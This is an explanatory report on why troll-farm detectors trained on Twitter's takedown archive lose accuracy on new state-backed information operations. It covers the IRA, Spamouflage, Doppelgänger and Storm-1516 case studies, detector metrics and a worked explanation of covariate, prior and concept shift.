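# Why Troll-Farm Detectors Fail on New Campaigns: Distribution Shift in Information Operations

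## What troll-farm detectors are and what they learn from

A troll-farm detector is a program that uses a social-media account's public data to estimate how likely the account is to belong to an information operation. An information operation is an organised, covert effort to shape public debate through accounts that hide who runs them, and this report covers those run by or for a state. The posts on these accounts, which researchers call troll accounts, are usually written by a person under a false identity, sometimes with the help of software. A troll farm is a workplace that employs many such people. The best known is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation with links to the government, whose staff posed as ordinary Americans on Twitter around the 2016 US presidential election.

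Most detectors are classifiers, statistical models that a researcher fits to examples with known answers. The examples of trolls come from past campaigns, each a set of accounts that a platform removed and attributed together. The next campaign may have a different sponsor, language, subject or routine. Distribution shift is any such difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on, and it can greatly reduce a detector's performance. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, trained detectors on the text of posts, on how the posts spread, and on both together. When the test accounts came from the same state actor as the training accounts, the mean F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses trolls or flags genuine users) was between 0.84 and 0.92. When they came from a different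 state actor, it was between 0.52 and 0.55. No operator in that archived data was reacting to the detectors, so evasion cannot explain the fall.

### Three different tasks

Finding accounts run by a state operation means identifying who is behind an account. People often confuse this with finding automated accounts, which is about how an account is run, and with finding false statements, which is about what a post claims. They regularly use tools made for one of these tasks on another, with poor results.

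One difference between social bots and troll accounts is automation. *Botometer 101* (2022), a tutorial for a widely used bot-detection tool, defines a social bot as an account that software controls at least in part. Linvill and Warren (2018), who collected the tweets of the IRA accounts, described these as troll accounts because they had human operators. Twitter (2018) also counted the two groups separately, reporting 3,841 accounts linked to the IRA and 50,258 automated accounts with Russian links that tweeted about the election.

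A bot detector can therefore miss a troll farm. In *Still Out There*, Im, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2019) ran Botometer on accounts that their own classifier had flagged as probable Russian trolls. These accounts scored an average of 0.91 on a scale that goes up to 5, against 0.54 for accounts that the classifier had not flagged. The flagged accounts were not confirmed trolls, but a search for bots would have missed most of them. A high bot score also doesn't show that a government is behind an account. Pew Research Center (2018) estimated that suspected bots posted 66% of all tweeted links to popular websites, so automation was common on the platform. Some state operations do automate heavily. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* described a Venezuelan operation that had its own app for automating supporters' retweets. A bot score may therefore be useful evidence about a particular operation,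 but it cannot establish who runs an account.

Whether a post is true is no better a guide to whether a troll farm runs the account. Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation*, found accounts from unrelated Iranian, Chinese, Russian and Saudi campaigns posting the same motivational quotes word for word, including one about remembering the good a friend has done. The quotes made no false claims, yet the accounts belonged to state operations. The same paper also describes the opposite case, in which a regular user innocently shares a false story about COVID-19. A troll account misrepresents who runs it, but any single post may be true, trivial or a matter of opinion. Only about 8.4% of the tweets that the IRA accounts posted in the period Twitter examined concerned the election.

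### The takedown archive

Outsiders can train troll detectors because Twitter (now X) published much of what it removed. In October 2018, it released the content of the 3,841 IRA accounts and of 770 accounts that appeared to come from Iran. The two sets contained more than 10 million tweets and 2 million images, videos and broadcasts, dating back to 2009. Twitter later released more sets, organized by country. The full collection, known as the takedown archive, became the field's main training material.

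The table lists some of the releases. The counts for Bangladesh and for August to November 2019 come from Saeed and colleagues, and the rest come from Twitter's announcements.

| Release | Accounts, by country of origin |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Russia 3,841; Iran 770 |
| January 2019 | Iran 2,617; Venezuela 1,960; Russia 418; Bangladesh 15 |
| June 2019 | Iran 4,779; Spain 130; Venezuela 33; Russia 4 |
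| August to November 2019 | Saudi Arabia 5,929; China 5,242; United Arab Emirates 4,248; Ecuador 1,019 |
| December 2021 | Mexico, China, Russia, Tanzania, Uganda and Venezuela, 3,465 in all |

Further releases added Cuba, Serbia, Turkey, Indonesia, Honduras and other countries. According to X, the final public archive contained 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts. The campaigns differ greatly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations*, counted 31,119 Chinese accounts with 14.3 million tweets, or about 460 tweets each. The 526 Cuban accounts in the same count averaged about 9,100. Training on the whole archive without correcting for campaign size therefore means training mostly on the largest campaigns.

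Twitter removed accounts for breaking its rules on manipulation, whoever ran them, but published in the archive only those it could tie to a state. Under the standard it set out in June 2019, Twitter had to find "clear, verifiable associations" with a state-affiliated actor, then check for hijacked accounts and analytical mistakes. The investigation could take several days or many months. Staff used private as well as public signals and exchanged information with governments, police and other platforms. For example, an FBI tip led to some of the removals that Twitter disclosed in 2021.

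Some of the data predates that standard and does not meet it. In January 2019 Twitter published 418 accounts that it could not definitively attribute to the IRA, though most seemed to come from Russia and behaved like earlier IRA accounts. It also published 764 accounts located in Venezuela that it could not firmly tie to any government's foreign operation. The following month it moved 228 accounts out of the original IRA set after concluding that a Venezuelan network had run them. Bloomberg (2019) reported that this correction invalidated central parts of its own earlier analysis of Russian trolling in 2017. Im and colleagues trained their classifier before the correction, so some of their "Russian trolls" may have been Venezuelan.

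The files hold profile information, posts, and attached images and videos. Each post typically comes with its text, time, language, hashtags, links, the accounts it mentions, and the name of the application that sent it. Deleted posts are missing. For accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, the public version replaces the user ID and screen name with a scrambled code, to protect anyone Twitter included by mistake. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) points out that the label applies to the account, not to the post. The archive contains an account's entire timeline, whether or not a given post served the campaign. If an operator took over somebody's old account, years of that person's genuine posts carry the troll label.

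Twitter's public releases ended with the December 2021 sets. From early 2022 the company gave new data only to approved members of the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. Members received 15 datasets on 24 August 2022, one of which covered the network described in Stanford's *Pro-Kremlin Twitter Network Takes Aim at Ukraine and COVID-19*. On 26 October, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, they received six more, according to Renée DiResta, then research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory (*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*).

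The supply of new datasets then stopped, mainly because the people who produced them had left. Dang (2023) reported in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the Consortium were gone. The company had been preparing at least a dozen more datasets before the sale, but members told Dang in January 2023 that they had received nothing for at least two months. The old public files stayed available, but researchers could no longer collect new accounts to compare with them because, as Seckin and colleagues note, the closing of Twitter's data interface made new collection prohibitively expensive. In 2026, X announced a takedown of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, but according to DiResta it disclosed little beyond their existence.

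### What the archive leaves out

The archive contains only troll accounts that somebody caught. A detector that finds nine in ten of them has been tested only on trolls that Twitter's staff already knew how to find, so this data can't show how it would do on the rest. Some trolls do escape. DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 81 China-linked accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them. HSToday relayed a BBC investigation that found hundreds of Russian and Chinese state propaganda accounts thriving on Twitter after the specialists who hunted them had left. The operations that escape are probably the more careful ones, in which case the archive makes trolls look clumsier than they are.

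The published files also omit the evidence behind each removal, such as the IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts that platform staff could see. Twitter said in 2019 that public signals such as an account's stated location, its content, its posting rate and the accounts it follows were not enough to attribute it to a state. An outside researcher therefore has the platform's verdict but not the reasons for it, and must look for patterns in public behaviour that correlate with the verdict. Such a pattern may be a real habit of the operation or just the subject it was working on that year.

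### From the archive to a working detector

To build their classifier, Im and colleagues started with one campaign, the IRA set of October 2018, and kept the 2,286 accounts whose users had selected English. They took the latest 200 tweets from each, because that was also the most they could get from an account outside the set in a single request to Twitter.

Next they needed control accounts, which are assumed to be genuine and serve as the negative examples. They drew 171,291 at random from users in the United States who had tweeted at least five times between 2012 and 2017. Seckin and colleagues instead looked, for each of 26 campaigns, for accounts that had used one of the campaign's hashtags on the same day as a troll account did, for a total of 303,000 controls. Tian and Rizoiu matched controls to campaigns by topic and volume of activity. Any choice of controls affects what a classifier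 learns, because it will use any difference between the two groups, including one the researcher created by accident.

A classifier works on numbers, so each account has to become a list of them, its features. Im and colleagues used five groups:

- the frequency of 5,000 common words and two-word phrases
- the frequency of 179 "stop words" such as articles, which non-native speakers tend to use differently
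- the share of tweets in each of 82 languages
- profile details such as the account's age, the length of its description and its number of followers
- behaviour, for instance tweets per day, the share of retweets, and the use of links, hashtags and mentions

Saeed and colleagues added the applications that sent an account's messages and the percentage of those messages sent in each hour of the day.

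Some detectors ignore the text of posts. *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) reduced each account to a sequence of actions (tweeting, retweeting, interacting with someone, staying silent), each paired with the feedback the account received, such as a retweet, a reply or nothing. A neural network then labeled equal-length stretches of the sequence as troll-like or not. An account's "Troll Score" is the share of its stretches labeled troll-like. Other detectors use networks, usually a coordination network, which is a graph linking accounts that behave alike, for example by sharing the same links or retweeting the same posts at nearly the same time. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* (Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson, 2023) combined graph features with content and tested the result across Russian, Chinese and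 Iranian operations.

In training, an algorithm finds the combination of features that best separates trolls from controls. In logistic regression, the simplest method Im and colleagues tried, each feature x gets a weight w, and for every account the program computes z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then turns z into a score between 0 and 1. The algorithm adjusts the weights until trolls tend to score high and controls low.

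To see which features mattered most, the team also trained a detector on each group separately. The one trained only on words found 79% of the trolls, compared with 40% for behaviour and 1% for profile details. The most distinctive term was "fukushima2015", which occurred 12,498 times in the trolls' tweets and once in the controls' tweets. It is very useful for detecting this campaign, but probably useless for detecting campaigns about other subjects.

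The last step is to set a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an account. Raising the threshold means flagging fewer genuine users but missing more trolls. The best threshold depends on which error is worse, and researchers disagree about that. Im and colleagues prioritised avoiding false accusations. Tian and Rizoiu penalised a missed troll twice as heavily as a false alarm when they trained their detector.

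### Counting the errors

Im and colleagues measured their classifier by ten-fold cross-validation: they divided the accounts into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. For logistic regression the averages they report correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troll accounts | 1,909 | 377 | 2,286 |
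| Control accounts | 523 | 170,768 | 171,291 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are trolls, here 1,909 of 2,432, or 78.5%. Recall is the share of trolls that the detector flags, 1,909 of 2,286, or 83.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.81. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector with high recall but very low precision still has a low F1.

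The false-positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that the detector flags, here 523 of 171,291, or 0.3%. But those 523 accounts make up more than a fifth of all flagged accounts, and that share grows as trolls become rarer.

Accuracy, the share of accounts that the detector classifies correctly, is nearly useless here, because a program that never flagged anyone would reach 98.7%, compared with the detector's 99.5% in the table. Two other measures are common in the literature. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for trolls and the F1 for controls. Here it would be about 0.90, because the controls are so easy to classify, while guessing on a test with equal numbers of trolls and controls gives about 0.5. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen troll scores higher than a randomly chosen control. It needs no threshold, and here it was 0.989.

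A method that combines many decision trees outperformed logistic regression on the same data, with 94% precision and 88% recall. The team still preferred logistic regression for new accounts because they thought a simpler model was more likely to generalize. They then ran it on 39,103 accounts that had recently mentioned prominent political journalists, and it flagged 1,466 (3.7%).

No archive could confirm which of these accounts were trolls, so three trained raters looked at 50 flagged accounts mixed with 50 unflagged ones, without knowing which were which, and scored each from 1 to 5 for its resemblance to a Russian troll. At least two of the three raters gave a score above 3 to 35 of the flagged accounts, and Im and colleagues treat that 70% as an estimate of precision outside the archive. The estimate is weak because the raters had prepared by studying the same IRA tweets that the classifier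 learned from, and they were looking for traits like heavy retweeting and posting only about politics. Their agreement with the classifier shows that the accounts resembled the IRA's, but the accounts of sincere, very active partisans may resemble them too. Twitter raised the same general objection a few months later, calling the search for accounts similar to those in its archive a flawed approach that often catches "legitimate voices".

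## How state-backed operations continue and change after exposure

When a platform removes a campaign, it deletes the accounts, but the organisation behind them can open new ones. Three operations linked to Russia and one linked to China have continued for years after their exposure. In each case, the operators kept some of the things a detector learns from and replaced others, such as the accounts, the subjects or the people who write the posts.

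### The Internet Research Agency after 2018

In April, July and November 2018, Facebook removed accounts that it attributed to the IRA, and Twitter published its large IRA dataset that October. By mid-2019, people associated with the agency were running a new operation with new staff near Accra, Ghana, under the name of a human-rights charity called EBLA. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia-funded troll farm targeting Americans runs out of Africa* reports that the operation had 16 Ghanaian employees and expanded to Nigeria in late 2019. Ghana's security services concluded that all of EBLA's money came secretly from Russia.

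One employee told CNN that she'd had no idea she would be working as a Russian troll, according to MyJoyOnline's *CNN reports how Russia is using Ghanaians to interfere in US elections*. Managers gave employees topics, such as police brutality or LGBT issues, and American articles to read. They also advised them to post in the late afternoon and at night, when Americans would be online.

Facebook and Twitter announced in March 2020 that they had removed the network. Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) analysed it for Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, in *IRA in Ghana*. They counted 71 Twitter accounts, 49 Facebook accounts, 69 Facebook pages and 85 Instagram accounts. The themes, mainly Black pride, racism and police violence, were close to those of earlier IRA work. Some images matched ones the IRA had posted in 2016 and 2017, but these were popular enough online that the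 Ghanaian staff may have found them independently.

Working methods had changed much more. Some accounts belonged to real people and showed their real names and faces. Employees copied much of their text from genuine users and news sites, and 93% of the tweets came from Twitter's Android app because staff worked on phones that EBLA had issued. For a detector trained on the 2018 set, several features could therefore have had unfamiliar values at once, including the sending application, the profile details and the stop words that Im and colleagues used to detect non-native English. A coordination network would have provided more evidence, because about 9,800 of the 42,475 tweets mentioned or retweeted another account in the operation, and ten accounts received 84% of those mentions and retweets.

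Removing accounts did not stop the work. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told the Washington Post that he had reported a suspicious set of accounts to Twitter in July 2019 and, after they were gone, found another set in September. When Twitter suspended the later accounts in February 2020, the operation's Instagram accounts all changed names. According to CNN, the man in Russia who ran the project told employees to create new accounts and keep posting.

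Later that year, Facebook found another group of people associated with the IRA. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues describe PeaceData, a left-wing news site that published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic. Its editors were invented people with AI-generated faces, a first for accounts linked to the IRA. Its writers were real freelancers, mostly beginners who apparently did not know who was paying them. Facebook's automated systems had already disabled some of the fake accounts, but the company began its investigation only after a tip from the FBI. It removed 13 accounts and two pages on 1 September 2020.

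Three weeks later, Facebook removed a network of one page, five profiles and three Instagram accounts. DFRLab's *Disinformation campaign removed by Facebook linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency* (2020) links the network to a blogging outlet that published in English and Turkish, mostly for audiences in Turkey and Europe.

Exposure shrank the operators' audience. The 71 Twitter accounts run from Ghana had about 68,500 followers in total, half as many as a single IRA account had in 2016. PeaceData's English Facebook page had 198 likes. Nimmo and colleagues think the operators were deliberately using fewer and more convincing accounts, though Facebook also caught PeaceData within months of its first posts there. Either way, small networks make it harder to train a classifier. Thirteen accounts are too few examples for a model with thousands of features, and the writing on PeaceData came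 largely from freelancers who may never work for the operation again.

### Spamouflage

Spamouflage is Graphika's name for a network of accounts that has promoted pro-China and anti-Western videos and cartoons on more than 40 platforms. The company has followed it since 2019 and attributes it with high confidence to Chinese state-linked actors. China denies interfering in US elections.

The accounts have changed topics with the American election calendar. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) reports that in 2020 they often criticised the US political system but rarely mentioned elections. Before the 2022 midterms they began attacking both parties and their leaders, and from mid-2023 they attacked individual candidates and the legitimacy of the vote. Some also began to pose as American voters. Graphika found 15 such accounts on X and one on TikTok.

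An operation can change its language and persona without opening a new account. One account on X opened in March 2023 with a Korean display name and posted Korean-language content from an established Spamouflage brand. Late that year it switched to English, put the US flag on its profile, renamed itself "Common fireman" and began posting almost entirely about American politics. The account before and after the switch would look like two different users to a classifier that uses words, language shares and profile details.

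The operators of another persona, Harlan Report, presented it first as a military veteran in New York, then as a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and finally as a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. As they changed its identity, they deleted old posts, including a cartoon attacking a Chinese virologist whom Spamouflage had often targeted. Graphika judged that they were very likely trying to hide the persona's past. Most of the accounts had few real readers, but one of Harlan Report's TikTok videos reached 1.5 million views.

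On 30 October 2026, days before the US midterms, Graphika's *The #Americans - Season 2* reported three more sets of activity on X:

- An account with 13,700 followers that Graphika considers the successor to one it had linked to Spamouflage and that is no longer on the platform. The profile names the old account and asks users to follow the new one.
- Four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity, which now promote a conservative American persona with 14,700 followers.
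- An account about Philippine culture with more than 200,000 followers, silent from 2022 to 2024, which now posts divisive material about the United States.

All three sets relied on accounts with earlier histories. The successor account has posts going back more than a decade, which suggests the operators bought it, hijacked it or kept it in reserve. Graphika could not tell whether the operators had stolen the Philippine account or its owner had sold it or lost control of it some other way, as Tang reported in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). When an account has changed hands, its age and follower count are misleading because they describe the previous owner. Any average over the whole timeline is misleading too. A detector that uses only the latest posts, as Im and colleagues' did, would at least analyze the current operator's activity.

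Some habits persisted. In July 2023 an account posing as an American posted a few words in Chinese about a utility bill and later deleted them. In 2026 all three sets contained full-width punctuation, the wide commas and full stops that a Chinese-language keyboard produces. The accounts still got most of their likes and reposts from one another, although the successor account also attracted real users. Linvill told Tang that Spamouflage is "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" and has been more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora. A detector built around the fake voters would miss this harassment, which has different targets and probably a different vocabulary.

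### Doppelgänger

Doppelgänger is named for its copies of real news sites, where it publishes invented articles. The US Justice Department has attributed it to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, acting at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) also names Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind it. The United States and the European Union have imposed sanctions, and the Justice Department has seized some of its domains.

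In October 2026 it was active again. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by a company that tracks online influence campaigns, describes a network aimed at the US midterms, Israel's election that month and the French presidential race of 2027. It had three parts:

- **Seed accounts.** More than 50 accounts, created on 6 and 7 September, posed as Israelis and French voters. Each posted once, in one of three synchronised waves between 7 and 9 October.
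- **Amplifiers.** More than 1,000 accounts spread the seed posts. Every one that Alethea sampled from the main group had opened within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October.
- **Cloned news sites.** Links in many of the posts led to copies of Israel's *Walla!* and France's *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*.

Each amplifier posted only about four times an hour, but together they produced about 80 quote-posts (posts that embed another post) a minute. Alethea estimates the total at 150,000 or more. X suspended many of the accounts within days, so by 10 October only about 38,000 of the quote-posts were still visible on the seed posts. The suspensions did not affect the websites. The operators had registered all three domains on 12 May 2025, two of them seven seconds apart, and had held them for 17 months before using them.

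In 2024 the network's personas were conservative voters who opposed aid to Ukraine. In 2026 they wrote instead that America was abandoning Israel and that the Democrats had turned against it. The French personas blamed President Macron's military spending for cuts at home. A text classifier trained on the 2024 posts would have had few examples of this vocabulary.

The method had hardly changed. Alethea had documented single posts in tightly timed bursts and the same style of hidden amplification in 2024, and the operators had cloned the same three outlets before, at slightly different web addresses. These similarities are the main grounds for Alethea's high-confidence attribution, but they are not conclusive because, as Alethea notes, commercial vendors sell parts of this toolkit to anyone. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site summarising a New York Times report, offers some independent support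 for the wider picture. It reports that US intelligence agencies had seen Doppelgänger and the Social Design Agency step up their work before the midterms, although the officials quoted did not know of the campaign Alethea had found.

A network like this is very hard to detect one account at a time, because a month-old account with a single post has no posting history, few connections and only a sentence or two of text. The accounts are conspicuous as a group because they opened together, posted together and repeated the same few dozen posts. The operators seem to have tried to hide this pattern too, since a few older, possibly bought accounts with fuller profiles amplified the posts on the same schedule.

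### Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is the operation that troll-account detectors are least suited to find, because it mostly pays real people to spread its stories. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Infektion's Evolution*, exposed it with the BBC in December 2023, and Microsoft later named it. Its method is narrative laundering. The operators first place an invented story somewhere obscure, such as a fake news site. They then pass it through sources that look more and more credible, chiefly paid influencers. Finally, genuine users repeat it without knowing where it came from.

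In *State-sponsored agenda setting* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Warren, Linvill and Saucier measured what this achieves by tracking 11 false stories released between July 2023 and December 2024. All of them claimed that Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky or his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts, a Bugatti or Cartier jewellery. The stories were easy to track because almost nobody had used words like "Bugatti" in posts about Zelensky before.

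For each story the team calculated the share of posts on X about Zelensky or his wife that contained the story's keywords, in the week of its release and in the four weeks on either side. This gave 9 weeks for each of 11 stories, or 99 observations, to which they fitted the equation

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + B₀Week0ᵢₜ + B₁Week1ᵢₜ + … + B₄Week4ᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

y is the share for story i in week t, and a is that story's average share in the four weeks before release. Each Week term equals 1 in its own week and 0 otherwise, so B₀ is the rise in the week of release, B₁ is the rise a week later, and so on. The last term, e, is the part of y that the other terms don't explain.

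Before release, the keywords appeared in fewer than 0.1% of posts about Zelensky. Their share rose by 7.6 percentage points in the week of release, was still about 1 point above its old level a week later, and was back to normal by the third week. The corresponding share of Google searches rose by 5.3 points in the first week and was 2.5 points up in the second.

Warren and colleagues also tested whether the stories displaced other accusations. They had a language model read a sample of 40,000 posts and mark those that accused Zelensky of corruption. The share of marked posts rose from about 10% to 17% in the week of release and then fell back, so the stories added to the total. Judged against human coders, 87% of the posts the model marked were correct, but it found only 58% of those it should have marked. The estimates assume that no other news caused the rises. This is easy to accept for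 "Bugatti" but harder for corruption in general, which people also discussed for other reasons.

Fact-checks made up only 0.3% of the sampled posts, even though the study period extends a year beyond the operation's exposure and fact-checkers answered nearly every story, often quickly. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) reports that the operation became more prolific in 2025. It has also found new targets. *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (DFRLab, 2026) describes an attempt to undermine trust in those countries' ability to defend themselves. In October 2026, a copy of the news site Euromaidan Press blamed Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk (Shandra, *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*, 2026). Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that new stories were still appearing shortly before their December interview (*Researchers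 Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, 2026).

Researchers disagree about how much Storm-1516 uses fake accounts. Viginum, the French government unit that investigates foreign digital interference, examined 77 Storm-1516 stories and found occasional fake accounts at the placement stage but no widespread use of coordinated ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, lists bot accounts among the usual amplifiers. Warren and colleagues repeated their analysis of X after removing every post by the 20% of users with the fewest followers, and the effects were similar or larger. That makes crude bots an unlikely explanation, though this filter would not remove bought accounts with an established following.

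If Viginum is right, a better classifier would not help much, because the influencers are who they say they are and hide only that they were paid. A detector that learned to flag accounts for repeating these stories would mostly flag people who sincerely believed them.

### Evasion and change of assignment

In these four cases, the operators made some changes to avoid discovery (evasion) and others because the sponsor wanted a new subject or audience (reassignment). The reassignments would have happened even if nobody had been looking for the accounts.

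Most changes of topic probably happen because operators are given new assignments. EBLA's managers handed out subjects to post about, and Spamouflage followed the election calendar. Doppelgänger's seemingly sudden turn to Israel was a move to another target on its contractor's list. Leaked documents from the contractor, the Social Design Agency, analysed by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, list Israel as a standing target along with France, Germany and the United States.

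Evasion is easiest to recognise when a change follows an enforcement action or has no other obvious use. The mass renaming on Instagram came just after Twitter's suspensions. Harlan Report deleted an old cartoon that tied it to Spamouflage, a change that gained it no readers. Doppelgänger's amplifiers shared posts in a form that keyword searches tend to miss.

Many changes both hide an operation and help it reach people. Facebook's head of security policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, said that the Russians worked through Ghana to make themselves harder to find, but the arrangement also supplied real people who could write in English all day. A bought account likewise hides its operator and comes with followers. The two goals can also conflict, because operators who want to keep their followers after a removal have to tell them where to go, and investigators can read the same message. The Spamouflage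 successor, for example, named its predecessor in its profile. The Instagram accounts in Ghana were also easy to trace after they were renamed, because old posts still asked people to follow the old names.

Reassignment happens whether or not a detector exists, so past campaigns can show how much it reduces the detector's performance. Tian and Rizoiu measured a drop of this kind between state actors. But archived campaigns contain no reaction to a detector built after them, so a good result on old data may overstate how well the detector would work against operators trying to evade it.

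The table compares the four cases. Its last column lists the detector inputs that each kind of change affects, except in the bottom row, which lists inputs that may still be useful.

| | IRA | Spamouflage | Doppelgänger | Storm-1516 | Detector input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Thousands of fake personas, then real Ghanaian staff, then 13 crafted personas | Thin personas, then supposed US voters and repurposed older accounts | New accounts for each wave, some possibly bought | Mainly paid influencers throughout | Profile, account age, followers |
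| Topic | Race and policing, then war, corruption and capitalism | US policy, then parties, then candidates and the vote itself | Ukraine aid, then US support for Israel | Zelensky's supposed purchases, then also Baltic defence | Words, phrases, hashtags |
| Language | Copied text, Ghanaian staff's English, freelancers' English and Arabic; Turkish in another network | Korean to English in one account | No clear change | No clear change | Language shares, stop words |
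| Posting pattern | Ghanaian staff posted for US daytime; PeaceData's pages posted a few times a day | Long silence, then new activity in one account | Same short, timed bursts | About one new story a week in 2023–24 | Hours, posting rate, action sequences |
| Infrastructure | Android phones in Ghana, then a news website | No clear change | New domains for the same cloned outlets | New fake and cloned news sites | Sending application, location, links |
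| Contractor | Charity in Ghana, then freelance writers | Unknown | Same two companies | Influencers hired to spread stories | Writing style, working hours |
| What stayed the same | Racial themes and some images in Ghana; accounts promoting one another | Mutual promotion; traces of Chinese-language software | Seed accounts, amplifiers, cloned sites | Placement, paid spread, uptake by real users | Coordination network, shared images and links; weak for Storm-1516 |

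## How a change of campaign makes a classifier wrong

A detector's weights reflect how common each feature was among past trolls compared with past controls. When an operator changes subject or routine, those proportions change, but the weights stay the same until someone retrains the detector. It then misses the operator's new accounts and keeps flagging genuine users who resemble its old accounts.

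### One account before and after a change of topic

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1.4% of the accounts in a training set are trolls, which is close to the share that Im and colleagues used. The odds that a randomly chosen account is a troll are 0.014 to 0.986, or about 1 to 70. If a feature is 20 times as common among trolls as among genuine accounts, finding it on an account multiplies the odds by 20. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so a detector can add up the evidence from different features.

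The starting log-odds are −4.25. A campaign hashtag that is 20 times as common among trolls adds 3.00, and heavy link-sharing, which is 4 times as common, adds 1.39. An account with both has log-odds of 0.14, or a probability of 53%, so the detector flags it when the threshold is 50%.

The operator then turns to vaccines. The same employee runs the same account and shares as many links as before, but drops the old hashtag. A sincere user who also shares many links keeps using it.

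| | Troll, old campaign | Same troll, vaccine campaign | Sincere user of the old hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting log-odds | −4.25 | −4.25 | −4.25 |
| Old hashtag | +3.00 | 0 | +3.00 |
| Heavy link-sharing | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.39 |
| Total | 0.14 | −2.86 | 0.14 |
| Score | 53% | 5% | 53% |
| Result | Flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged |

The vaccine hashtag adds nothing to the detector's score because it did not appear in the training tweets. Im and colleagues built a detector that counted only the 5,000 most frequent words and phrases in its training tweets, so a new hashtag would not have been a feature.

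Lowering the threshold to 5% would catch the troll again, but the detector would then flag every heavy link-sharer, and about 95% of them are genuine. Raising the threshold to avoid flagging the sincere user would miss any troll still working on the old campaign, because that troll and the sincere user have identical scores.

The arithmetic is simpler than a real detector's. It assumes that hashtag use and link-sharing are unrelated within each group, and it doesn't count a missing feature as evidence. If many of the old trolls used the hashtag, counting its absence would push the vaccine account's score below 5%. Logistic regression handles overlapping features better, but its weights also stay fixed after training.

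### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for an account's features and y for its label, troll or genuine. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of features and label, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

A detector estimates P(y | x), the probability that an account with features x is a troll. P(x) is how common those features are among all accounts, P(x | y) is how common they are among trolls or among other accounts, and P(y) is the share of accounts in each group. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2011) collected the many names researchers had given to changes in these quantities and proposed one set of definitions.

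**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, trolls and genuine users might start posting about vaccines at the same rate, so that posting about them doesn't help identify who runs an account. A moderator who scans only new accounts also causes covariate shift if account age is one of the detector's features. A detector that had learned P(y | x) perfectly would be just as reliable as before. Real detectors fit well only where they had many training examples, so their scores for unfamiliar accounts are partly guesswork.

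**Prior shift** is a change in P(y), the share of accounts that are trolls, while trolls and genuine users each behave as before. It happens when an operator opens more accounts, or when a researcher trains a detector on equal numbers of trolls and controls and then uses it where trolls are rare. In the worked example, training on equal numbers would change only the starting log-odds, to 0, and the flagged account would score 99% instead of 53%. Anyone who knows the true share of trolls can correct this without retraining, but on a live platform nobody knows that share. Precision also falls as trolls become rarer.

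**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), the probability that an account with given features is a troll. In the example, after the operator leaves, nearly all the accounts that combine the old hashtag with many links are genuine, but the detector still gives them a 53% probability of being trolls.

Something similar probably happened to Im and colleagues' detector. In their training data, the word "maga", from Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", appeared about 1.4 times per thousand troll tweets and 0.2 times per thousand control tweets. They then ran the detector on accounts that had mentioned political journalists. In a sample of the accounts it did not flag, #MAGA appeared about 1.3 times per thousand tweets. People who write to political journalists are far more political than random Americans, so if most of these users were genuine, the word had lost nearly all its value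 as evidence of trolling.

A new topic can therefore cause covariate shift or concept shift, depending on who takes it up. If only the operator does, the new hashtag becomes a sign of a troll and the old one no longer is. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify such cases by whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Troll detection is the second type, because an operation produces its accounts' posts as a disease produces symptoms. For this type, they count a change in P(x | y) as concept shift if the share of trolls stays the same.

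The right repair depends on the kind of shift. Under pure covariate shift, a researcher can give more weight to old examples that resemble the current accounts, which requires no new labels. After a concept shift, the old labels are misleading, and reweighting the examples will not reveal that a hashtag has changed its meaning. A new operator may change several factors at once. In 2011, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered that case impossible to solve.

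The takedown archive adds another shift because of how accounts enter it. An account is included for being a troll and also for behaving in a way that Twitter's staff could catch. This kind of selection can produce any of the three kinds of shift, whereas selection based only on an account's visible features would produce at most covariate shift, and selection based only on the label would produce at most prior shift.

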